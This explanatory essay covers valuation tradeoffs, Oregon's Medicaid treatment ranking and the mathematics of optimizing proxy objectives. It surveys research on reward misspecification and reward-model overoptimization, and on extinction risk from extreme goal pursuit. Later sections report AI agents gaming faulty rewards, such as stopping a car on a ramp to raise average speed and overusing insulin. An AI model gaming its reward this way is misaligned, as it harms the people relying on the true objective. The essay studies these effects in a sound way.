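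In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a value of $10 million per life to a hypothetical 1 percent risk that advanced AI kills everyone. At that rate, removing the risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when he estimates that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

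In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and measures to reduce the risk. As spending on these measures rises, each further dollar is a greater sacrifice because people have less left to consume, and the measures have diminishing returns. Jones therefore does not recommend spending $100,000 per person. Spending should stop when the utility lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the resulting fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones uses the usual value of life to estimate what survival is worth relative to a dollar at current consumption.

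In a simplified example, a person with logarithmic utility earns $86,000 this year and can pay only out of that income, and surviving into future years is worth $10 million to them at the current value of a dollar. To remove a 1 percent risk of death completely, this person would pay up to 86,000 × (1 − e^(−100,000/86,000)), or about $59,000. The limited budget makes this amount well below the $100,000 given by linear extrapolation, but it is still more than two thirds of a year's income.

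Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. This conclusion relies less on extrapolation than the $100,000 figure does, because someone who gives up 1 percent of their income is still close to the status quo and values a dollar much as before. The size of the risk and the effect of spending on it are much less certain. The main weakness here is missing data, because nobody can estimate either from past extinctions.

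The value of survival is still partly extrapolated. Workers who accept a small additional risk of death expect their families and everyone else to go on living if they die, whereas human extinction would kill everyone at once. Multiplying the value of one life by the number of people alive counts extinction as many separate deaths. If people also care about humanity continuing, this calculation omits part of the loss, which the value of a statistical life does not measure, and more spending would be justified.

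### Oregon's ranking of treatments

In 1989, Oregon passed a law to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To pay for this, the state would cover fewer treatments. A new Health Services Commission had to rank treatments so that the legislature could decide how far down the list it could afford to go.

The commission surveyed 1,001 residents by telephone. They rated symptoms and limitations, such as trouble walking, on a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 100, good health. The commission combined these ratings with doctors' estimates of how patients would fare with and without each treatment, and then calculated:

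cost of treatment / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Oregon's draft list, released in May 1990, covered about 1,600 combinations of a condition and a treatment. A lower result meant a higher priority. *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (Hadorn, 1991) drew attention to some of the list's strangest entries. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

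| Treatment | Rank | Gain in quality of life (0 to 1) | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 371 | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 372 | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Splints for jaw joints | 376 | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $123 |
| Appendectomy | 377 | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, can both be fatal without surgery. In this table, an appendectomy has about 145 times the benefit of capping a tooth but costs 151 times as much. The state could cap 151 teeth for the same money, and under the formula those caps have a slightly higher total value than the life the appendectomy would save.

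Hadorn argued that cost-effectiveness analysis conflicts with the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, so he did not think better data would solve the problem. Most people would not let someone die of appendicitis to cap 151 teeth, even if they had rated the conditions exactly as the commission recorded.

David Eddy, another physician and an expert on cost-effectiveness, offered a different explanation the same year in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* He argued that the commission had not tested the method fairly, because its information on costs and benefits was poor and many of its categories combined patients with very different prospects. On this view, the strange rankings were a reason to correct the data and keep the formula.

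Errors in the data could easily have produced the rankings in the table. A gain of 0.08 from capping a tooth means that a patient who has the treatment scores eight points higher on a 100-point scale than one who doesn't. If the true gain were 0.008, the cost per unit of benefit would be ten times as high, and tooth capping would drop far below an appendectomy. Few survey methods can measure such small differences reliably.

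But correcting this error would not remove Hadorn's objection, because the formula would then give about 1,455 caps the same value as one life saved. In any weighted sum, enough small benefits will outweigh a death. The people surveyed had rated states of health one at a time. They had not said how many people with a damaged tooth they would treat instead of saving someone's life, so the commission was applying their ratings to a kind of choice they had not considered.

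Ubel and colleagues tested this step in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996). They asked people to value several conditions by standard methods, and also asked how many cures of a less serious condition would do as much good as saving a smaller number of lives. People gave much more priority to saving lives than their own valuations implied. Errors in Oregon's cost figures can't explain this difference, since the comparison did not use them. The result supports Hadorn's diagnosis, although people may also have struggled to imagine the total benefit to a large number of patients.

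Oregon's commission dropped the formula as its main method. It sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by their importance to patients and society. The top category covered treatments that prevent death from sudden illness and lead to full recovery, so an appendectomy now came before minor dental work regardless of cost. The commissioners then ranked treatments within each category, mainly by expected benefit, and moved many of them by hand. Their 1991 list had 709 entries, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

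The new list still used quality-of-life ratings from the telephone survey to measure benefit. In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying the ratings could reflect prejudice against people with disabilities. Oregon removed the ratings from the ranking and received approval in March 1993.

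## What an optimizer does with a fitted weighted sum

Oregon's commissioners could see that their list ranked tooth capping ahead of appendectomies and move treatments by hand. An optimizer that maximizes a fitted objective makes no such corrections, and if the objective is a weighted sum, it often allocates everything to one good.

### Why one good gets everything

Suppose a planner has a budget B to divide among several goods. Each unit of good i costs cᵢ, no matter how many units the planner buys, and adds wᵢ to the objective. A dollar spent on good i then adds wᵢ/cᵢ. If m is the highest of these ratios, any allocation the planner can afford satisfies:

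Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ (wᵢ/cᵢ) × cᵢxᵢ ≤ m × Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ mB

To reach the maximum of mB, the planner has to spend the whole budget on the good with the highest ratio. This is a corner allocation, with every other good at its minimum. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest ratio, when any split between the tied goods scores equally well.

Adding more goods to the weighted sum does not make the result more balanced, because the proof holds for any number of goods. Each added good either has the highest ratio and takes the whole budget, or gets nothing. A longer list can also make the corner worse. Suppose people really value the sum of the square roots of the amounts of n equally costly goods. Moving from an equal split to a corner is then as bad for them as losing half of every good if there are two goods, 90 percent if there are ten, and 99 percent if there are a hundred.

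This problem matters mainly when an optimizer controls enough resources to change the whole allocation. An agency with a small grant is usually right to spend it all on the programme with the highest value per dollar, because the grant is too small, compared with what people already have, to change anyone's tradeoff rates.

### How a small change in the rate reverses the result

In the example where x and y must add up to 100 units, an optimizer that maximizes 1.1x + y chooses (100, 0). If a researcher rewords the question and people give a rate of 0.9 instead, the optimizer chooses (0, 100). It puts all 100 units into x at any rate above 1 and into y at any rate below 1. The shift from 1.1 to 0.9 is small compared with the changes in some survey rates, which rewording has altered by a factor of three or more.

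The optimum under the square-root function is much less sensitive to the rate. The best share of x is r²/(1 + r²), where r is the rate at the status quo. This share is about 55 percent when r is 1.1 and about 45 percent when r is 0.9.

If people's values follow the square-root function with a rate of 1.1, the best allocation is only 0.1 percent better than the status quo, while the corner at (100, 0) is 26 percent worse. The gain from the best allocation is equivalent to only about 0.1 more units of each good. The corner would be an improvement only for someone who started with less than 1 unit of x.

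In this example, the shape of the curve matters far more than the rate. A planner who has the right curve but uses a rate of 0.9 instead of 1.1 ends up 0.5 percent below the best allocation. Using a straight line leaves the planner 26 percent below it, even with the right rate.

### Vinegar and bouillon cubes

The diet problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. George Stigler considered 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, and made an educated guess that the cheapest diet would cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. According to *History of the Diet Problem*, nine clerks with desk calculators found the true minimum in 1947, which was $39.69, or 0.6 percent less than Stigler's guess. The calculation took them 120 person-days.

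Both the cost and the nutrients in this problem are weighted sums of the amounts of food, so some cheapest diet has no more foods than there are requirements. If a menu contained more than nine foods, a planner could adjust their amounts together without changing any of the nine nutrients. Either this adjustment or its reverse would not raise the cost, and the planner could continue until one of the foods disappeared. Repeating this leaves at most nine foods, so at least 68 of Stigler's 77 are unnecessary.

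George Dantzig, who invented the method the clerks used, later tried to plan his own meals by computer. According to *Optimized Diet*, a section of a textbook on linear programming, the first solution included several litres of vinegar a day. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included about 200 bouillon cubes a day.

The story may not be entirely true, but the textbook's own example has a similar result. A restaurant has to add fibre and vitamins A and C to each dish, using carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumbers. The cheapest mix costs 7 cents and includes 290 grams of pickled cucumber, because cucumber provides the most fibre for each cent. Carrots and cabbage are included only to meet the vitamin requirements. If fibre were the only requirement, the cheapest addition would be 400 grams of cucumber alone.

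Figures for vinegar's price and nutrient content can be accurate for a spoonful, but a diet with several litres of it is harmful in ways those figures don't measure. When Dantzig excluded vinegar, the optimizer chose bouillon cubes instead, but he could at least check each menu before eating anything on it.

### When costs rise

The corner result depends on constant costs. If each additional unit of a good costs more than the last, an optimizer stops adding to it once the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, such as happiness and beauty, whose total value is x + y. Both start from zero, and resources limit them to:

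2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a good doubles the resources that good uses. The best allocation has about 3.32 units of each good, for a total value of 6.64. Putting everything into x would give only 4.25.

A balanced optimum like this also tolerates errors in the weights. If an analyst gives x a weight of w instead of 1, the optimizer chooses x so that 2^x = 20w/(1 + w). A weight of 1.1 raises x only from 3.32 to 3.39, and the optimizer drops y completely only when the weight reaches 19.

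Costs often rise in practice, as when an agency that keeps cleaning the same river runs out of cheap measures. But a powerful optimizer might also find new ways to produce a good cheaply in large amounts, which would flatten the cost curve and make a corner more likely.

### Goods missing from the objective

Sometimes an objective leaves out a good completely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The robot's objective is a proxy objective, meaning the one the optimizer maximizes, as distinct from what people value. Every attribute uses some of the limited resources and has a minimum level.

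"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot maximizing a proxy utility function settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

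Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with 5 units of each good, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy score rises throughout. Overoptimization is the stage at which further increases in the proxy score reduce what people value.

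Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition is that, for every u, the set of states that resources allow and that have a utility of at least u is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges. This set ignores the minimum levels of the attributes. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either beyond the available resources or bad.

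They prove that when this condition holds, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy eventually lowers utility below any given level. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the extra utility from increasing an attribute, divided by the extra cost, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. With constant weights and constant costs, this ratio stays constant. If people's values really were a weighted sum, a corner could be what they wanted.

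### Neth's balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the missing goods can't fall very far. In the example with happiness and beauty, the world starts with 2 units of each, and an optimizer maximizes happiness alone. The total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off even though beauty has disappeared. Compactness holds in this case, but the harm in the theorem would occur only if beauty could fall further below zero.

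Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks every allocation in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, yet maximizing happiness alone leads to the same poor allocation. A good condition should not depend on the scale used to measure utility.

Neth proposes two alternatives:

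- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one of the goods missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some missing good is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the status quo.

Under Minimal Balance, fully optimizing the proxy never leads to the best state. Under Actual Balance, it leads to a state worse than the status quo. If happiness and beauty both start at 3 units, Actual Balance holds, because the total is 6 and no allocation without beauty exceeds 4.25. Actual Balance fails if both start at 2 units.

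Actual Balance is itself a judgment about extreme allocations, but people can make it without knowing a tradeoff rate. They only have to compare the present world with one in which a good is at its minimum. This is easy for drinking water and harder for, say, the number of snail species in a lake. Neth also notes that these results describe where optimization ends but don't cover how quickly it gets there.

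### Missing goods and goods with the wrong weight

A fitted weighted sum usually includes every good the researchers asked about, but some of the weights may be wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover this case, and Neth mentions it only as a different kind of proxy.

With constant costs, a wrong weight can be just as harmful as a missing good, because a good whose weight is slightly too low gets nothing. With rising costs, omitting a good is much more harmful than misweighting it. The table shows the value lost relative to the best feasible allocation, first when the favoured goods have weights three times too high, and then when the proxy omits the other goods. The calculations assume that no good can fall below zero.

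| Example | Favoured goods weighted three times too high | Other goods omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of x and y, constant costs, square-root values | 26% | 26% |
| Recommendation system, squares add up to at most 100 | 11% | 29% |
| Happiness and beauty, each unit doubles the cost | 6% | 36% |

Omitting a good is even worse when it can fall a long way. If beauty could drop as low as −10, an optimizer that ignored it would push it there to free a tiny amount of resources for happiness, and the total would be about −5.7. An optimizer that gave beauty a third of the proper weight would lose only 6 percent. When each additional unit of a good takes steeply more resources, including the good with a rough weight is much safer than leaving it out until someone can measure it properly.

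### Why optimizers favour overestimates

Optimization also makes random errors more important. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, it will be about 2.5.

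The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, more than twice the figure in the original paper, and a 73 percent chance of choosing the best option. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chance of choosing the best option is 98 percent.

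The same calculation applies to fitted weights. Suppose the goods are equally valuable per dollar, and 95 percent of the fitted weights are within a factor of three of the truth. With ten goods, the one with the highest fitted weight will typically look about 2.4 times as valuable as it is, and with a hundred, about four times. If the optimizer maximizes a weighted sum and costs are constant, this good gets the whole budget. An error shared by every weight doesn't change which good is chosen.

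An optimizer is especially likely to choose options whose values are uncertain. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes five options worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five that would lose $20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the losing options about 90 percent of the time. Allocations far from the status quo resemble these losing options because their estimated values are extrapolated and so are the least reliable.

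Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. This works if the analyst knows how reliable each estimate is. But Arbital argues that a search over very many options will tend to find the ones whose estimates are less reliable than the analyst thinks.

### Disappointment and harm

An option can fall short of its proxy score and still be the best choice. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with the observation that if a proxy and people's values are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, choosing the highest proxy score is the best strategy. For instance, if true values and errors have the same spread, a high score is on average half error and half real value. But if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, almost all of the top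 option's score is error, and its true value is likely to be about average.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify the optimizer's curse as a case of regressional Goodhart, the variant in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. They consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

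Extremal Goodhart is a closer match for extrapolated tradeoff rates. It occurs when a proxy reaches extreme values in circumstances very different from those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen:

- Model insufficiency: the fitted relationship was too simple, but the difference was too small to notice in ordinary circumstances. An example is a curve that omits higher-order terms because they are tiny near the data.
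- Change in regime: the fitted relationship was correct where people observed it, but a different one applies elsewhere. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

The straight line through the square-root function illustrates model insufficiency, and a lake that becomes unsafe for swimming below some level of water quality illustrates a change in regime.

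These errors are systematic, unlike the random ones in the optimizer's curse. If value is concave, a straight line never underestimates an allocation, and the overestimate grows as the optimizer moves further in the same direction. The errors therefore do not average out, and an optimizer with enough resources to reach a corner will find the largest of them without searching many options.

### A low average error can hide a bad optimum

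AI developers often check a learned reward function by comparing its scores with people's judgments of typical outputs. A low average error on this test doesn't guarantee that the output with the highest reward is good. The reward function can be badly wrong about an output that almost never occurs with hardly any effect on the average, and an optimizer will still choose that output if it has the highest score.

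*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reward is a weighted sum, with 60 percent of the weight on true acceptability and 40 percent on a misleading feature.

| Output | How often it normally occurs | True acceptability | Misleading feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
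| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 over normal outputs, but C has the highest reward and is the least acceptable of the three.

How much this matters depends on the amount of optimization. If a system produces n outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will choose C whenever C appears.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that C appears | Average acceptability of the chosen output |
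|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little optimization helps because it usually means choosing A over B. With 20 outputs to choose from, the benefit disappears, and with 100 the system does much worse than it would by choosing at random.

In the example with 100 units of x and y, the weighted sum is also almost exactly right near the status quo, but an optimizer maximizing it would still choose the corner.

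### How much optimization it takes

The claim that optimizing a proxy eventually leads to a bad outcome is different from the claim that it does so after a particular amount of optimization. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make this distinction in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They state the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity", without taking a position on whether it is true. They call this a weak version because it concerns only the limit of optimization. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization is dangerous and how this depends on the goal. Someone could accept the weak version and still think that real systems will never reach the dangerous level.

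The two-good example is too simple to test a claim about extinction, but it shows why the amount of optimization matters. Suppose an optimizer starts at (50, 50) with a weighted sum that favours x, and moves steadily towards (100, 0). People's true values follow the square-root function, with one of three tradeoff rates at the status quo.

| True rate at the status quo | Amount of x at which value peaks | Amount of x at which the gain is gone | Change in value at (100, 0) |
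|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69 | 85.5 | −15% |
| 1.1 | 55 | 59.5 | −26% |
| 0.9 | no gain | no gain | −33% |

The corner is worse than the status quo in every row, but how far the optimizer can move before people are worse off than at the start depends on the true rate. It can move about 35 units if the rate is 1.5 and 9.5 units if it is 1.1. If the rate is 0.9, the weights favour the wrong good and even the first step is harmful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that when a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers performance on the true objective.

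Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the quality of the objective and the capability of the optimizer together. They compare an AI system that acts at random with a highly capable one that maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. A coding system acting at random at an electricity company would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to produce a change that anyone accepted. The capable system could rearrange the world in ways that are disastrous for people.

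Marklund and colleagues assume that the capable system with the unrelated objective does far worse than the random one. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains a very large amount of information about people's preferences. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. These proofs are only as convincing as the assumption, which is more plausible for a system that can change almost anything than for one that can only adjust a few budgets.

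An objective can't convey more bits of information about people's preferences than the data behind it contains. A yes-or-no vote provides at most one bit, so the 6,567 people in the water survey, with six votes each, provided at most about 39,400 bits. All of those votes were about improvements of seven points or less.

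## Experiments with trained systems and their tradeoff rates

Researchers can test mathematical predictions about faulty objectives by training a system on one objective and grading it with another. They can also look for tradeoff rates in language models by asking them the survey questions that economists ask people.

### Wrong weights and wrong goods

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI agents in four simulations: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards. Four included the right goods but gave one too little weight. The other five measured the wrong thing, or only part of the right one. They then made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger and checked whether the true reward fell.

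| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Only a weight is wrong | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | No | Yes | Yes |
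| Covid | Health cost too small | Yes | No | No |
| Covid | Political cost left out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Yes | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of financial cost | No | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse with one of the four misweighted rewards and with four of the other five faulty rewards. This fits the earlier calculation that a rough weight does much less harm than a missing good when each further gain in one good requires giving up more of another. But network size is only one measure of capability, and training time also mattered. In Riverraid, the agent whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement improved at first, then lost true reward as training continued. The researchers also designed all nine faults themselves, so the results don't show how often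 misweighting does harm in practice.

The abrupt changes came from new strategies. When the reward was average speed, agents with small networks let a car merge onto a highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time. In most of the simulations, the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated even in fully trained agents, so checking the correlation would have given little warning.

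In the diabetes simulation, the true objective was to minimize a patient's total costs. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one avoided visit was worth about 4,200 units. The faulty reward counted only the health risk. Agents with larger networks lowered that risk with so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

### The crash rate a driving reward accepts

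When a self-driving car's reward function is a weighted sum, the weights set a tradeoff rate between arriving and crashing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this rate for nine published reward functions. They first compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions scored the drive that crashed higher.

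A reward function for driving determines how often a car can crash before leaving it parked scores higher. If a successful 1 km trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores −90 and staying parked scores 0, driving and parking score the same on average when there are nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 9.5 km. To raise that distance to 100,000 km, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million.

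Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers have in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

These weights came from trial and error, not from anyone's judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Eight research teams described their methods to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or attributes until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues argue that a designer who worries that a large penalty would teach a beginner never to move can start with a small one and raise it as the agent improves. Otherwise, a weight that suits a poor driver in one simulator is likely to stay in place for a better driver on other roads.

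Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when developers infer a reward from human behaviour using a slightly wrong theory of how people act. In the worst case, the inferred reward weights can be far from the true ones, but only if people deviate from the theory at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the theory. Results from experiments with simulated biases and real human data were consistent with this bound.

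This guarantee covers the weights but not what an optimizer does with them. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between two rewards, so they could not put an upper limit on the loss in performance without knowing the environment.

### Optimizing a learned reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and graded its answers with the large one.

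They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of a model's outputs have moved from where they started. If d is its square root, the true reward R followed two curves:

- Choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. In the first, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

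Reward models with more parameters or more data gave better results, although they learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger language models did not overoptimize more than smaller ones, whereas larger agents did in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in true reward.

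Later work found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the model has gone through the training data once.

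### How much more data helps

A developer might hope to solve the problem by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the possible gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. In this model, the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of the others, so the comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared. A developer can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among the 2M or fewer that people compared. The expected quality of the best answer in a large random sample rises very slowly as the sample grows.

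If p is 1 and K is not the constraint, the limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 percent.

Real reward models can generalize from one answer to another, so Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used a model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. For the smallest reward model, the highest true reward followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992). A curve in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), and a straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571). The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were wrong.

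The test questions were new, but the same language model wrote both the test answers and the training answers. The experiment therefore shows how slowly more data helps with familiar kinds of answer.

### Rewards outside their training data

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested systems on material unlike their training data, after training them with rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On a harder set of medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. The damage was greatest on material outside the training data.

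Reward models that judge robots from images have a related weakness. *CriticHack* (2026) found that one such model's errors were hidden in the cases that optimization makes more common. It also cites work in which a robot reward model gave credit for handling the wrong object. These results resemble the earlier example of an output that was too rare to affect the average error but had the highest reward.

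The studies from 2026 therefore support the earlier finding that optimizing a learned reward helps at first and does harm later. More data raises peak performance, but slowly. It is less clear how much of the harm comes from wrong tradeoff rates, because a reward model can put the right value on handling the right object and still fail to detect that the robot picked up the wrong one.

### Language models and the water survey

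Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six language models the water-quality survey from the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a programme at a stated annual tax. They varied the improvement, the region, the tax and the household's income, and asked every question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes. They cast the models as advisers because an adviser who recommends paying less for a strictly larger improvement than for a smaller one has made a mistake, whatever the household's tastes.

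Some older models failed the simplest test, which is whether yes votes fall as the price rises. When the household's income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times on programmes for single watersheds, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for a distant watershed but hardly at all for the household's own.

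The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of price, scope and income that the researchers could score. Their valuations were still far above those of the people who took the original survey. The table shows estimates in dollars per year for a household income of $75,000.

| Programme | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Surveyed households |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level better, local watershed | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
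| Everything at least second-best, local watershed | 1,808 | 3,156 | 492 |
| One level better, distant watershed | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| One level better, whole region | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |

Over all nine programmes, Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The ratios between programmes are often closer to the human ones. For example, the second programme's value is about 1.6 times the first's for both Sonnet 5 and the surveyed households.

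A model can also pass a scope test when its valuations rise much more slowly than the size of the good. The whole region is about 25 times as large as the local watershed and contains it, but both models valued the regional improvement only 27 percent more highly. Their valuations rose much faster with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, the estimates imply an income elasticity of 1.0 to 2.2, compared with the 0.59 that Drupp and colleagues found in people. At an elasticity of 2.2, doubling a household's income multiplies the value by 4.6.

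The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Haiku voted yes every time at a tax of $3,000, but when the researchers asked for the highest tax it would accept, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Letting Haiku and GPT-4o reason before naming a figure more than doubled their answers.

Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so the flat responses may partly reflect a bias towards one option. They also warn that a model could pass by following a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Such a rule could give consistent answers in the survey without being a good guide elsewhere.

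### Booking a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. They fitted a weighted sum to the choices and compared the resulting values, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those from an earlier study of hotel guests in Hong Kong.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
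|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Club access, user on a business trip | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 |

Here the relative values also differ. Hotel guests would pay about six times as much for a harbour view as for free cancellation, while all three models rank free cancellation first, so rescaling every dollar figure would not correct the mismatch.

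Rewording the prompts changed Gemini's values only a little, but it changed GPT-4o's more and Llama's so much that some became negative. Changing the descriptions had a large effect on all three models. Shortening the description of the club cut its value roughly in half. Adding a sentence or two about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the view almost doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could exploit this by describing its rooms at greater length.

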